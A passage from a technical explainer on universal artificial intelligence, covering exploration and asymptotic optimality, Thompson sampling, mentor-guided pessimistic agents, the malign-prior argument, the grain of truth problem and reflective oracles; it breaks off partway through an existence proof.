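The prior doesn't have to be contrived for this to happen. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example with a discount factor of 0.9. A safe action always pays 1/2. A risky action pays 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent gives probability 1/2 to the risky action never paying, and probability 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each starting step i = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Trying the risky action once at step 0 is worth

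0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875,

which is better than 0.5, so the agent explores early in its life. But if it tries the risky action at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action never pays rises to 102/103. Any further try is then worth at most

102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455,

so the agent never tries again, even if the action starts to pay at step 101. There are no traps in this example, and every calculation the agent makes is correct.

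### Thompson sampling

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, showed that a different use of the same posterior does achieve asymptotic optimality. William Thompson proposed the method in 1933 for choosing between options with unknown payoffs. Their version repeats three steps:

1. Draw one environment at random from the posterior, so that an environment with 5% of the weight has a 5% chance.
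2. Follow the policy that would be optimal in that environment for one effective horizon, which is the number of steps that contain all but a small fraction ε of the discounted future. (With a discount factor of 0.9 and ε at 1%, this is 44 steps.)
3. Update the posterior on what happened, reduce ε a little, and draw again.

Some of the environments the agent might draw are too optimistic. When it follows their policies, the rewards are lower than predicted and these environments lose weight. Others are too pessimistic, and acting on them may never expose the error. But the weight of the true environment doesn't shrink to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it, or others with equally good policies, and the rewards it then gets reduce the weight of the pessimistic ones. The theorem is that in every environment of a countable class, the expected gap between the agent's value and the best achievable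 value goes to zero. This holds for any prior that gives each environment positive weight, including dogmatic priors.

The lazy agent's dogmatic prior gives only 5% to the generous world, where departing from laziness is rewarded. With this prior, a Thompson sampler draws the generous world once in 20 draws on average. It therefore stays lazy for about 19 stretches before trying something else, which is about 840 steps if each stretch lasts 44. If the generous world had a weight of one in a billion, the sampler would need about a billion draws to draw it once. The prior still determines how long the agent takes to learn, though no longer whether it learns, and the theorem gives no rate of convergence.

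If hell is real, however, the same draw sends the agent there permanently. This still counts as success under the theorem, because every policy is optimal in a place where all rewards are 0. Leike and colleagues therefore caution against reading too much into asymptotic optimality. They also prove that the average regret per step goes to zero if the environment always lets an agent recover from its mistakes and the discount function meets some mild conditions. Regret is the total reward an agent loses compared with the best informed policy. Without recovery, no policy can guarantee this result, because two environments might differ only in which of two first actions leads to heaven and which to hell, and any agent risks choosing wrongly.

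Thompson sampling can keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as they become rare. Strong asymptotic optimality requires the gap between the agent's value and the optimal value to go to zero with probability 1. Deterministic policies can't achieve this, and in 2016 it was not known whether randomised ones could. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) showed that they can, using an agent called Inq, which is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. The proof requires the agent's effective horizon to stay bounded, and the paper leaves open whether any agent can achieve strong asymptotic optimality when its horizon grows without bound.

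### Why thorough exploration is dangerous

Cohen and colleagues assume that the true environment contains no heaven, meaning that the agent's value never approaches the maximum of 1. They show that, for any given event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will then, with probability 1, either cause the event or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in their term, incapacitated.

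The proof first shows that an asymptotically optimal agent must try every computable course of action infinitely often in any situation that keeps recurring. Suppose it tries one only seven times. Some computable environment behaves just like the true one until the eighth try, then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent never makes the eighth try, so it behaves the same way in both environments. In the second, it keeps passing up a value of 1, which contradicts asymptotic optimality. The same argument works for any finite number of tries. If one of these courses of action destroys the agent with a probability of at least 1% each time, the chance of surviving 1,000 tries is at most about 0.00004, and the chance of surviving forever is zero.

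Weak asymptotic optimality, which requires only that the gap goes to zero on average over time, leads to nearly the same result. The dangerous opportunity then has to arise in a fixed share of all time steps, not just infinitely often. Cohen and colleagues call Thompson sampling weakly optimal, although the 2016 paper proves that the expected gap goes to zero and leaves weak optimality open. But Cohen and colleagues also state that Thompson sampling tries everything in the required sense, and Leike and colleagues had already accepted that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap in case it contains hidden treasure.

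AIXI's tendency to stop exploring seems reasonable to Cohen and colleagues in light of their theorem, although it had looked like a defect. Asymptotic optimality therefore seems the wrong goal for an agent in a dangerous world. As an example of reasonable caution, one of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, though this meant he might miss out on being able to fly.

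### Pessimism with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. The agent ranks environments by posterior weight and takes the most probable ones until their combined weight exceeds a share β of the total, say 95%. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across these environments. Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it can ask the mentor, perhaps a human, to choose an action for it.

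To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent samples an environment and a model of the mentor from its posteriors and calculates the value that mentor would achieve there. It asks when this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or when its own worst-case value is 0. Over time the agent's value becomes at least as high as the mentor's, and the probability of asking falls to zero. The agent may still end up acting differently from the mentor. For example, if the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads gives twice the reward, the agent picks heads more than half the time.

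The safety theorem concerns any event E that has not yet happened. With a probability of at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c · w),

the agent never causes E for the first time, although the mentor might. Here w is the prior weight of the true environment μ. The proof considers a copy of μ that gives a reward of 0 for ever once E has happened, and c is the copy's weight divided by that of μ. This is the same device as the false hell in a dogmatic prior, put to good use. Until E happens, the copy fits the data exactly as well as μ does, so their ratio stays at c. Misleading data can reduce the weight of μ for a while, but the chance that it ever falls to 1/k of its initial value is at most 1/k. If β is high enough, the copy therefore probably always stays among the environments the agent considers, and causing E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent either finds a better action or asks the mentor.

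The designers don't need to define E or be able to recognise it, but a program must be able to detect it within the time and memory limits that define the agent's class of environments. The true environment and the mentor's policy must both be in the classes the agent considers, and the rewards the agent actually receives must always stay above some positive minimum. The mentor must also be trustworthy, because once the mentor has caused a catastrophe, the theorem no longer gives any assurance that the agent won't repeat it.

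The required pessimism can be extreme. If w is 0.1 and c is 0.001, limiting the risk to 1% requires a β of 0.999999. For a universal prior, w would be far smaller, but Cohen and Hutter suggest first letting the mentor act alone for a long time, then using the resulting posterior as the new prior. This is a form of the early-data remedy in which a trusted mentor chooses the actions. They offer no tractable algorithm for a powerful agent of this kind and no bound on how long the agent takes to match the mentor.

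### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, propose another form of caution, which is to treat a semimeasure's missing probability as complete ignorance about what comes next. Theorists usually read it as a chance of death, but Wyeth and Hutter say they know of no strong argument that it matches a real chance of dying. A program that stops printing may simply make no prediction about what comes next.

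A semimeasure ν then stands for a whole set of ordinary probability measures, one for each way of distributing the missing probability among the possible continuations. To value a policy, Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, a generalisation of expected value, which here equals the expected utility under the worst measure in the set:

Choquet value of u = the minimum, over all measures p in the set, of the expected value of u under p,

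where u is the utility of a complete history.

The two readings can recommend different actions. In an example from the paper, action 1 pays 1 and is safe. Action 2 pays 2, but each time there is a 1/2 chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1. If the missing probability means death, always choosing action 2 is worth only 2/3. If it means ignorance, the worst that can follow is a reward of 1 at every later step, because no lower reward exists in this example. The value V of always choosing action 2 then satisfies

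V = 1/2 × (1 + V/2) + 1/2 × 1,

which gives V = 4/3, so action 2 is now better.

When 0 is a possible reward and no reward is negative, the worst continuation gives zero reward, so the two readings agree and AIXI's usual value is already a worst-case value. For more general utilities, the Choquet value is sometimes easier to compute, because a program can approximate it from below when it can't approximate the value under the death reading that way. But as Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge, ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. One could instead redistribute the missing probability, but AIXI Labs still listed finding a principled way to do this as an open question in 2026.

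None of this fixes a dogmatic prior. The false hells it predicts give a reward of 0 at every step and can keep producing output forever, so they can mislead the agent even when no probability is missing.

### Is the standard prior itself malign?

The remedies so far mostly assume that an ordinary universal prior, built on a sensible machine, would be harmless. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that it might not be. The argument has six premises:

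1. The universal prior includes programs that simulate entire universes. If a universe has simple laws its program can be short, and the prior doesn't penalise the enormous running time.
2. Intelligent beings evolve in some of these universes.
3. Some of them realise that agents elsewhere base important decisions on the universal prior, and they want to influence those decisions.
4. A program that simulates a universe also needs a rule for reading off its output from some place in that universe. The beings can work out which places have short rules and control what appears there.
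5. The beings can reproduce the data that such an agent has seen so far, by simulating the universes where these agents are likely to live. Their program then fits all the evidence, and its forecasts can depart from the truth when an important decision comes up.
6. Programs of this kind have at least as much total weight as the honest program that describes the agent's own universe and the position of its sensors.

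Suppose, with made-up lengths, that the laws of either universe take 300 bits. The honest program needs another 200 bits to locate the agent's camera. The malign program needs 50 bits for a simple reading rule and, in effect, 100 more to select this agent's data from all the streams that the beings might copy. This selection can take few bits because the beings copy only streams that affect important decisions. The honest program totals 500 bits and the malign program 450, so the malign program has 2^50 (about a million billion) times as much weight.

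Solomonoff's guarantee of at most K mistakes doesn't rule out harm from a malign program. Such a program loses all its weight when it makes a wrong forecast with certainty, but one wrong forecast at the right moment may be enough to cause the harm, particularly if the agent can fall into a trap.

The sixth premise is the easiest to attack. Nobody knows the program lengths, and changing the universal machine could reverse the comparison. Beings with different aims would compete for the same simple output locations, so each group would get only part of the available weight, and their influences might partly cancel out. The beings also have to anticipate a predictor that no program can compute, though they may need only a rough idea of its forecasts, since their main task is to match the data.

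Another reply is that real predictors have limited computing power and could never simulate a civilisation. A prior that penalised long running times would also reduce the weight of programs that do so, but it would penalise programs that simulate the agent's universe in full without manipulating the data as well. Wyeth thinks the problem is unlikely to matter in practice. One can also accept the argument but deny that the predictor is making a mistake. If most of the weight really belongs to worlds where somebody is manipulating the data, then an agent that trusts its prior should expect manipulation, and anyone who finds this absurd has a reason to reject the prior.

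## What is the grain of truth problem?

The grain of truth problem is to find a wide class of policies that contains the best responses to beliefs over that class. If several agents choose their policies from such a class and hold beliefs over it, each can give positive probability to the others' actual policies, and Bayesian learning can work for all of them. Such a class is hard to find because the agents have to predict one another.

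### Agents that simulate each other

In matching pennies, two agents each secretly choose heads or tails. Agent A wins if the choices match, and agent B wins if they differ. Suppose each agent has a copy of the other's program. A runs B's program to find out what B will choose and then chooses the same, while B runs A's program and then chooses the opposite. The B that A simulates begins by simulating A, which begins by simulating B, and so on, so neither program ever reaches a choice. Each must run the other's program to the end before choosing, so if both finished, each would have taken more steps than the other, which is impossible.

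A time limit ends the regress only by making one agent weaker. If A stops simulating B after a million steps and plays heads, and B has a much higher limit, B can simulate A to the end and win every round.

Better prediction methods don't help either. If both agents are deterministic and predict correctly, A's choice must equal B's and B's must differ from A's, which is impossible. *New paper* (2016), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies similar reasoning to a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program will halt. An agent with this device can predict ordinary programs, but not another agent with the same device, because the second agent could work out the prediction and do the opposite.

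Agents can avoid this regress by randomizing. If both agents toss fair coins, each can correctly believe that the other will play heads with probability 1/2, and neither can do better by changing its policy. Their policies form a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which each is a best response to the others. Game theorists often avoid the regress by assuming that the players are already in equilibrium. But Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) object in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that this assumption doesn't explain why agents who start out uncertain about one another would learn to play any particular equilibrium.

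### Why AIXI cannot believe in another AIXI

AIXI considers every lower semicomputable environment rather than simulating its opponent directly. An environment is lower semicomputable if a program can approximate its probabilities from below. A world that contains a second AIXI isn't lower semicomputable, so AIXI doesn't consider it.

Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *On the Computability of AIXI* that no program can compute AIXI's actions. Suppose one could. Then there would be a computable environment that runs this program alongside the agent, gives reward 0 as long as the agent acts as AIXI would, and gives reward 1 forever once it does anything else. AIXI's prior assigns this environment some positive weight w. As AIXI keeps receiving reward 0, its forecasts for its own policy become accurate, so the value it expects from continuing falls towards 0. But every reward so far had probability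 1 in this environment, so the environment's weight never falls below w, and deviating always has an expected value of at least w. AIXI must therefore eventually deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

A program can't approximate AIXI's action probabilities from below either. A deterministic AIXI gives one action probability 1 and the others 0, so a program could wait until the approximation for some action rose above 0 and then output that action. That would compute AIXI, which is incomputable. When two AIXIs play a game such as matching pennies, where each learns the other's moves, a lower semicomputable description of the first one's environment would make the second computable in the same way. The first AIXI therefore gives its true environment a weight of zero, which no evidence can raise. It might still predict its opponent fairly well using a computable imitation, but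 dominance no longer guarantees this.

Allowing more powerful hypotheses only moves the problem to a larger class. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026), a project supervised by two founders of AIXI Labs, describes the case where every hypothesis is a program with access to a deterministic oracle. A stronger oracle makes the old ideal predictor's forecasts computable, but it also enlarges the class of hypotheses. However strong the oracle, no program in the new class can compute the ideal predictor for that class.

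### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

The phrase "grain of truth" comes from a theorem about agents who learn to predict one another. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, consider a game that a fixed group of agents repeats forever. In each round all of them choose actions simultaneously, and their payoffs depend only on that round's actions. The theorem has four assumptions:

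1. Each agent knows its own payoffs, though not necessarily anyone else's.
2. Everyone observes all the actions after each round.
3. Each agent has beliefs about the others' policies, updates them by Bayes' rule, and follows a policy that maximises its expected discounted payoff given those beliefs.
4. The true course of play is absolutely continuous with respect to each agent's beliefs. This means that any event with positive probability under the policies the agents really follow also has positive probability under those beliefs.

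The conclusion is that for every ε greater than 0, with probability 1, the agents from some time on play almost as they would in some ε-Nash equilibrium. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, each agent's value is within ε of the best it could achieve against the others' actual policies. "Almost" means that the probabilities of future play are close to those under the equilibrium.

The first step of the proof uses a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. It shows that under absolute continuity, each agent's forecasts of the entire future converge to the true probabilities, so the agents eventually respond optimally to nearly correct forecasts. These forecasts may still be wrong about what would happen after actions that nobody takes. For example, two agents may cooperate for ever because each believes that the other would punish any defection, although one of them would in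 fact forgive it. Their policies needn't form an equilibrium, but their behaviour is the same as in an equilibrium where both would punish. The second step generalises this example by constructing policies that produce nearly the same play as the agents' own and respond to each deviation as the deviator expected. This is possible because everyone sees who has deviated.

The fourth assumption is much stronger than it looks. Suppose an agent's opponent tosses a fair coin each round, and the agent believes the coin has an unknown bias, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share of heads will converge to exactly 1/2 with probability 1, but the agent gives that event probability 0, as it would for any other single value. Absolute continuity therefore fails, even though the agent's forecasts for the next toss become accurate. Absolute continuity would hold if the agent gave the hypothesis "fair coin"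 any positive weight, however small, and this weight is called the grain of truth.

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem assumes a grain of truth, and more recent work often does too. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) extends the theorem to language-model agents, which it models as sampling from their beliefs instead of maximising expected payoff. It proves that their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium in a large class of repeated games if each agent's prior contains a grain of truth about the others. To support this assumption, we need an example of a wide class of policies that satisfies it, but impossibility theorems by John Nachbar and by Dean Foster and Peyton Young suggested that there might be none.

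### Two definitions

To state the property exactly, let P be a class of policies and G a class of games. From the point of view of agent i, the game and the other agents' policies together form a single environment, its subjective environment, written σᵢ. Let ξᵢ be the mixture that represents the agent's beliefs about this environment. Wyeth and colleagues say that P and G contain a grain of truth if, for every agent i, every game in G and every choice of the other agents' policies from P,

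- σᵢ is absolutely continuous with respect to ξᵢ, and
- some policy that is optimal in ξᵢ belongs to P.

The first condition allows each agent to learn about the others. The second ensures that an agent acting on its beliefs remains one the others can learn about.

This is enough for Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, in which the agents know the game. For unknown games, Wyeth and colleagues use the strong grain of truth property. It keeps the second condition but requires ξᵢ to be a sum, with positive weights, over a countable class of environments that includes every possible σᵢ. The agent's beliefs then dominate the true environment. Their convergence result for unknown games concerns agents that use Thompson sampling, so for that result P must contain the Thompson sampling policy instead of the optimal one.

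Absolute continuity does not guarantee dominance. Suppose an opponent cooperates until a random round and then defects forever, and the probability that it first defects in round n is 2^(−n). An agent believes that this probability is 2 · 3^(−n). The agent gives positive probability to every round in which the first defection could occur, so absolute continuity holds. But the true probability is about 29 times the believed one for round 10 and more than 1,600 times for round 20, and the ratio grows without limit.

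### A class that works

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the property with an example that goes back to Kalai and Lehrer. Two agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. In any single round, each agent does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each gets 0.75 if both cooperate and 0.25 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 1 and the other gets 0.

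The class consists of the "grim trigger" policies g(1), g(2), g(3) and so on, together with g(∞). The policy g(t) cooperates before round t and defects from round t onwards, but if either agent defects earlier, it defects in every round after that. The policy g(∞) never defects first.

The best response to any belief over this class is also in the class. Once either agent has defected, every policy in the class defects forever, so the best response is to defect forever too. Before that, both agents have cooperated in every round, so there is only one possible history of each length, and the agent only has to choose when to defect first, if at all. Its policy is g(s) if it chooses round s, and g(∞) if it never defects first.

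For example, suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 thinks that its opponent is either g(10) or g(∞). It has no reason to defect before round 9. In round 9, defecting is worth

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.325

against either opponent. Continuing to cooperate unless the opponent defects is worth 0.75 against g(∞), but only 0.2775 against g(10), which will defect in the next round. If the agent gives g(∞) a probability of more than about 10%, its best response is g(∞). Otherwise it is g(9), which defects one round before g(10) would.

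If both agents start with positive weight on every policy in the class, each has a grain of truth about the other, whatever the exact weights. Their play therefore converges to an equilibrium in which they either cooperate forever or, from some round on, defect forever.

Adding one more policy can destroy the property. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. MIRI considers an agent who thinks that its opponent probably always defects but might be playing tit-for-tat. With the payoffs above and a 5% probability of tit-for-tat, always defecting has a value of about 0.254, and no policy in the enlarged class does better. But the agent can get about 0.273 by defecting in the first round and, if the opponent cooperated in that round, cooperating from then on, even though tit-for-tat retaliates once. Grim trigger policies never return to cooperation after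 a defection, and tit-for-tat never defects first, so the best response is outside the class.

One could add this policy too, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that the other agent's beliefs then change to account for it, and its best response may change to a policy that is again missing from the first agent's class. Repeating this infinitely often and collecting all the policies doesn't guarantee success either, because each policy is a best response to beliefs over some earlier stage, and the agents now need best responses to beliefs over the whole collection. The class has to be a fixed point, meaning that it already contains the policies that are optimal given beliefs over it.

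### Two trivial solutions and what lies between them

A very small class can be a fixed point. For any Nash equilibrium of a known game, each agent's class can contain only its policy in that equilibrium. Every agent is then correctly certain of what the others will do and responds optimally. But the agents learn nothing, and they have to agree on an equilibrium in advance. For example, when two drivers meet on a road, both keeping left and both keeping right are equilibria. If one driver is certain that everyone keeps left and the other keeps right, the first driver's beliefs have no grain of truth.

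At the other extreme, the class of all policies contains every best response, but it is too large for a useful prior. Even if the agent has only two actions and observes nothing, each deterministic policy is an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, and there are uncountably many such sequences. A prior can give positive weight to only countably many of them, since fewer than 100 policies can have a weight above 1%, fewer than 1,000 a weight above 0.1%, and so on. Spreading the prior continuously over all the sequences doesn't help. Whatever an agent's beliefs are, some policy always takes an action that has a probability of at most 1/2 under them, like the sequence that proves M is not estimable, so the infinite sequence of actions it takes has probability 0 under those beliefs.

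The class of all computable policies isn't closed under best responses, although it seems a natural compromise because it is countable and includes everything that an opponent running an ordinary program could do. Matching pennies provides a counterexample. Suppose some computable policy π were a best response to a mixture that gives every computable policy positive weight. Another program could run π to compute its next choice, then make the choice that beats it. This opponent is computable, so the mixture contains it, and the agent would learn to predict its moves almost with certainty. A best response would then win nearly every round, but π loses every round, so π can't be a best response.

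The first non-trivial solution came 22 years after Kalai and Lehrer's paper, according to Wyeth and colleagues. It uses reflective oracles, devices that may answer at random in exact borderline cases. The solution required a countable class of policies that contains every computable policy and, for each agent, a best response to a mixture over that same class.

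## What is a reflective oracle, and why does it escape self-reference paradoxes?

A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers whether a program's probability of producing a given output is above a given threshold, even if the program calls the same device. If the device always had to give a definite answer, some programs would make it contradict itself. It avoids the contradiction because it may answer at random when the probability exactly equals the threshold.

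### Why a halting oracle is not enough

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it eventually halts. Suppose a program H could do this. Somebody could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, loops forever if H reports that D halts, and halts if H reports that D loops. Whatever H reports about D is false, so H can't exist. (A program can always obtain its own code, by a standard result called Kleene's recursion theorem.)

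Now suppose H is a device that supplies correct answers without computing them. The device has to be right only about ordinary programs, and D is no longer one because it calls the device. This removes the contradiction, but the device can't decide whether programs like D halt, and any stronger device has the same limit one level up. Computability theorists call these levels the arithmetical hierarchy. Leike and Hutter describe the machines at each level as able to query a halting oracle for the level below.

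The paradox remains even if the device doesn't have to decide whether programs halt. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, consider a weaker device that must report the output, 0 or 1, of any program that produces one, but may report either value for a program that loops. A program can ask this device what the program itself will output, and then output the opposite. This program always halts, so the device must report its output correctly, but whatever the device reports will be wrong. Requiring a definite answer therefore causes a contradiction even for programs that halt.

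### The definition

Reflective oracles answer questions about probabilities instead. In the version of Wyeth and colleagues, a query names four things:

- a program T, which may toss coins and call the oracle,
- an input x,
- an output symbol a from some finite alphabet, and
- a threshold p, which is a fraction between 0 and 1.

Roughly, the query is whether T outputs a on input x with probability greater than p. The oracle answers 1 for yes and 0 for no. It draws each answer independently, even when a query is repeated, so its probability of answering 1 to each query describes it completely.

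Let λ(a | x) be the probability that T halts with output a on input x when the oracle O answers its calls. O is reflective if, for every T and x, there are numbers q(a), one for each symbol, such that

q(a) ≥ λ(a | x) for every symbol a, and Σ q(a) = 1,

and O answers the query (T, x, a, p)

- with 1 if p < q(a),
- with 0 if p > q(a),
- with 0 or 1, at random and with any probabilities, if p = q(a).

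If T is certain to halt with one of the symbols, its output probabilities already sum to 1, so each q(a) must equal λ(a | x). For a program that outputs "heads" with probability 1/2, the oracle must answer 1 at a threshold of 0.49 and 0 at 0.51. At exactly 0.5, it may give either answer or randomise between them. For a given program, input and symbol, the oracle may randomise at no more than one threshold, and at none if q(a) is irrational, because thresholds are rational.

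The definition is circular because λ depends on the oracle's answers and those answers depend on λ. It states a condition that an oracle must meet, but not how to build one. A proof must therefore show that some oracle meets the condition for all programs at once.

### The contrary program

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates the definition with a version of the liar paradox. A program that can output either A or B queries the oracle on whether the program's own probability of outputting A is greater than 1/2. It outputs B if the answer is 1 and A if the answer is 0.

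Let r be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to this query. The program outputs A exactly when the answer is 0, and it always halts, so

q(A) = 1 − r.

If r is 1, the program never outputs A, so q(A) is 0, which is below the threshold of 1/2, and the oracle should have answered 0. If r is 0, the program always outputs A, so q(A) is 1 and the oracle should have answered 1. So no deterministic answer is consistent. Most random answers also fail. If r is 0.7, for example, q(A) is 0.3, which is below 1/2, so the oracle should always have answered 0.

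The oracle may randomise only if q(A) equals the threshold, which means that 1 − r = 1/2, and so r = 1/2. The program then outputs A with probability exactly 1/2, so the definition permits any answer. As Leike and colleagues point out, every reflective oracle has to answer this query with 1 exactly half the time. If the program used a threshold of 1/3, the same calculation would give r = 2/3.

The paradox requires an answer that equals its own opposite, or r = 1 − r. This equation has no solution if r must be 0 or 1, but r = 1/2 solves it once r can be any number between them. The oracle still gives useful information about the contrary program, because its answers at thresholds of 0.499 and 0.501 show that the program behaves like a fair coin.

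The fresh randomness in each call matters in games such as matching pennies. Suppose one agent chooses its side with a single query on which the oracle randomises. If repeating the query always gave the same answer, the other agent could make the same query, learn the first agent's choice and win every round. Because the answers are independent, the other agent learns only that the choice is random.

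### Completion

Suppose a program outputs A with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.3, and loops forever with probability 0.2. The definition requires q(A) and q(B) to sum to 1, so the missing 0.2 must be divided between them. Any division is allowed, so q(A) can lie anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7. This division, called completion, turns a semimeasure into a probability measure. Fallenstein (2015), in *Multibit reflective oracles*, explains it as pretending that every machine keeps producing output, with an arbitrary distribution for whatever it fails to produce.

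Solomonoff's rescaling would keep the ratio of 5 to 3 and give A a probability of 0.625. A reflective oracle may do the same but doesn't have to. It may also complete two programs differently even if their output probabilities are identical, because the numbers q are defined for each program rather than for each output distribution.

This freedom prevents people from using a reflective oracle as a general halting oracle. To test whether an ordinary program halts, one might write a second program that runs the first and outputs A if it halts. If the first program halts, q(A) is 1. If it doesn't, the second program outputs nothing and q(A) can be any number from 0 to 1, including 1, so the oracle's answers may be the same in both cases.

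Leike and colleagues prove that no other test works with every reflective oracle either. They use a reflective oracle that is limit-computable, which means an ordinary program can approximate its answers without knowing how close it is. If a halting test worked with this oracle, a program could use the test to calculate, to within 1/3, the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the contrary program's question about the program itself. The program could then output the opposite of the more likely answer. Because this calculation involves no randomness, the program's output would be certain, and the oracle would have to predict it with certainty. But the program would always output the opposite of that prediction, which is a contradiction.

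### Finding a probability by binary search

A program with access to a reflective oracle can find q(A) to any precision by repeatedly halving an interval. It first queries the threshold 1/2. An answer of 1 means q(A) is at least 1/2, and an answer of 0 means it is at most 1/2. The program then repeats this with the midpoint of the remaining interval.

If q(A) is 0.3, for example, the first five queries go as follows:

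| Threshold | Answer | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 3/8 | 0 | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 5/16 | 0 | 0.25 to 0.3125 |
| 9/32 | 1 | 0.28125 to 0.3125 |

Ten queries determine q(A) to within about a thousandth, and twenty to within about a millionth. If a threshold equals q(A), the answer may be random, but either answer leaves q(A) as an endpoint of the remaining interval, and later queries shrink the interval toward it. So any program that can call the oracle can estimate q. With more than two symbols, the program does a separate search for each symbol.

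The search passes T's code to the oracle instead of running T, so it finishes even if T loops forever or tries to predict the searching program. Two agents can therefore each estimate the probabilities of the other's actions with a fixed number of queries, whereas they would never finish if they simulated each other directly.

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor use a similar search to replace a program that may loop with one that halts with probability 1. For a program with outputs 0 and 1, let q be its completed probability of outputting 1. Each query in the search gives the next binary digit of q, so for q = 0.3 the answers begin 0, 1, 0, 0, 1. After each query, the new program tosses a fair coin. On heads it outputs the digit it has just found, and on tails it goes on to the next. It outputs the first digit with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and so on. These probabilities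 are the place values of the binary digits, so the program outputs 1 with probability q. It makes two queries on average.

Ordinary programs have no counterpart to this, as Eisenstat (2017), in *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem*, explains. Suppose there were a master program f that always halted and could imitate every program that always halts with output 0 or 1. Given a program's number i and an input n, f would output what program i outputs on n. Consider the program

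g(n) = 1 − f(n, n).

Suppose a program f always halts, and f(i, j) gives the output, 0 or 1, of the i-th always-halting program on input j. The program g(j) = 1 − f(j, j) also always halts, so it has some number i. Then f(i, i) = g(i) = 1 − f(i, i), which is impossible if f(i, i) is 0 or 1. Turing's universal machine avoids this contradiction because it is allowed to loop, and it loops on this input. Eisenstat shows that, with a reflective oracle, a master program can halt with probability 1 and reproduce the output probabilities of every such program. If f is this master program, f(i, i) outputs 1 with probability 1/2. Swapping 0 and 1 leaves that probability unchanged, so g(i) also outputs 1 with probability 1/2, and there is no contradiction.

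### The existence proof

The contrary program involves only one equation, but a reflective oracle has to satisfy infinitely many at once, because programs can query it about programs that query it about other programs. Wyeth and colleagues prove that this is possible by finding a fixed point, adapting a proof by Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano.

In the proof, a candidate consists of two infinite lists. The query list gives each query a probability of receiving the answer 1. The evaluation list gives each program a probability distribution over output symbols, and these distributions will later provide the numbers q. A "program" here includes its input and the current contents of its memory, so running it for one step gives another program on the list. The two lists need not agree.

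The consistency map takes a candidate and returns the set of all candidates that satisfy the following rules:

1. The new query list gives a query with threshold p the probability 1 if the old evaluation of the named symbol is above p, and 0 if it is below p. If the two are equal, any probability from 0 to 1 is allowed.
2. If a program's next step is to halt with a symbol, its new evaluation gives that symbol probability 1. If it halts without a valid output, any distribution is allowed.
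3. If the next step is an ordinary computation, the new evaluation is the old evaluation of the program that results. If the step is a coin toss, it is the average of the old evaluations of the two possible results.
4. If the next step is an oracle call, the new evaluation is r · (old evaluation after the answer 1) + (1 − r) · (old evaluation after the answer 0), where r is the old query list's probability of the answer 1.

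A fixed point is a candidate that belongs to its own set, so the old and new lists are the same. At a fixed point, each evaluation is at least the probability that the program outputs the symbol within one step, hence within two steps, and so on for any number of steps, so it is at least λ. The evaluations also sum to 1 by construction, so they can serve as the numbers q, and the query list is a reflective oracle. For a program that returns to the same state forever, the rules require only that its evaluation equal itself. Every distribution satisfies this, which is why completion can be arbitrary.

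It remains to show that a fixed point exists. Brouwer's fixed point theorem says that any continuous function from a solid ball to itself leaves at least one point where it was. Shizuo Kakutani extended this in 1941 to maps whose values are sets, and Ky Fan extended Kakutani's theorem to infinitely many dimensions in 1952. Fan's version applies if three conditions hold:

1. The space of candidates is non-empty, convex and compact. Convex means that a mixture of any two candidates, entry by entry, is also a candidate. Compact means here that every infinite sequence of candidates has a subsequence that converges, entry by entry, to a candidate. Both hold because every entry is a number from 0 to 1 and every evaluation sums to 1.
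2. The map gives every candidate a non-empty, closed and convex set. This holds because the rules either fix an entry or let it vary over a full range.
3. The map has a closed graph. This means that if a sequence of candidates converges, and a sequence of candidates consistent with them also converges, then the second limit is consistent with the first.

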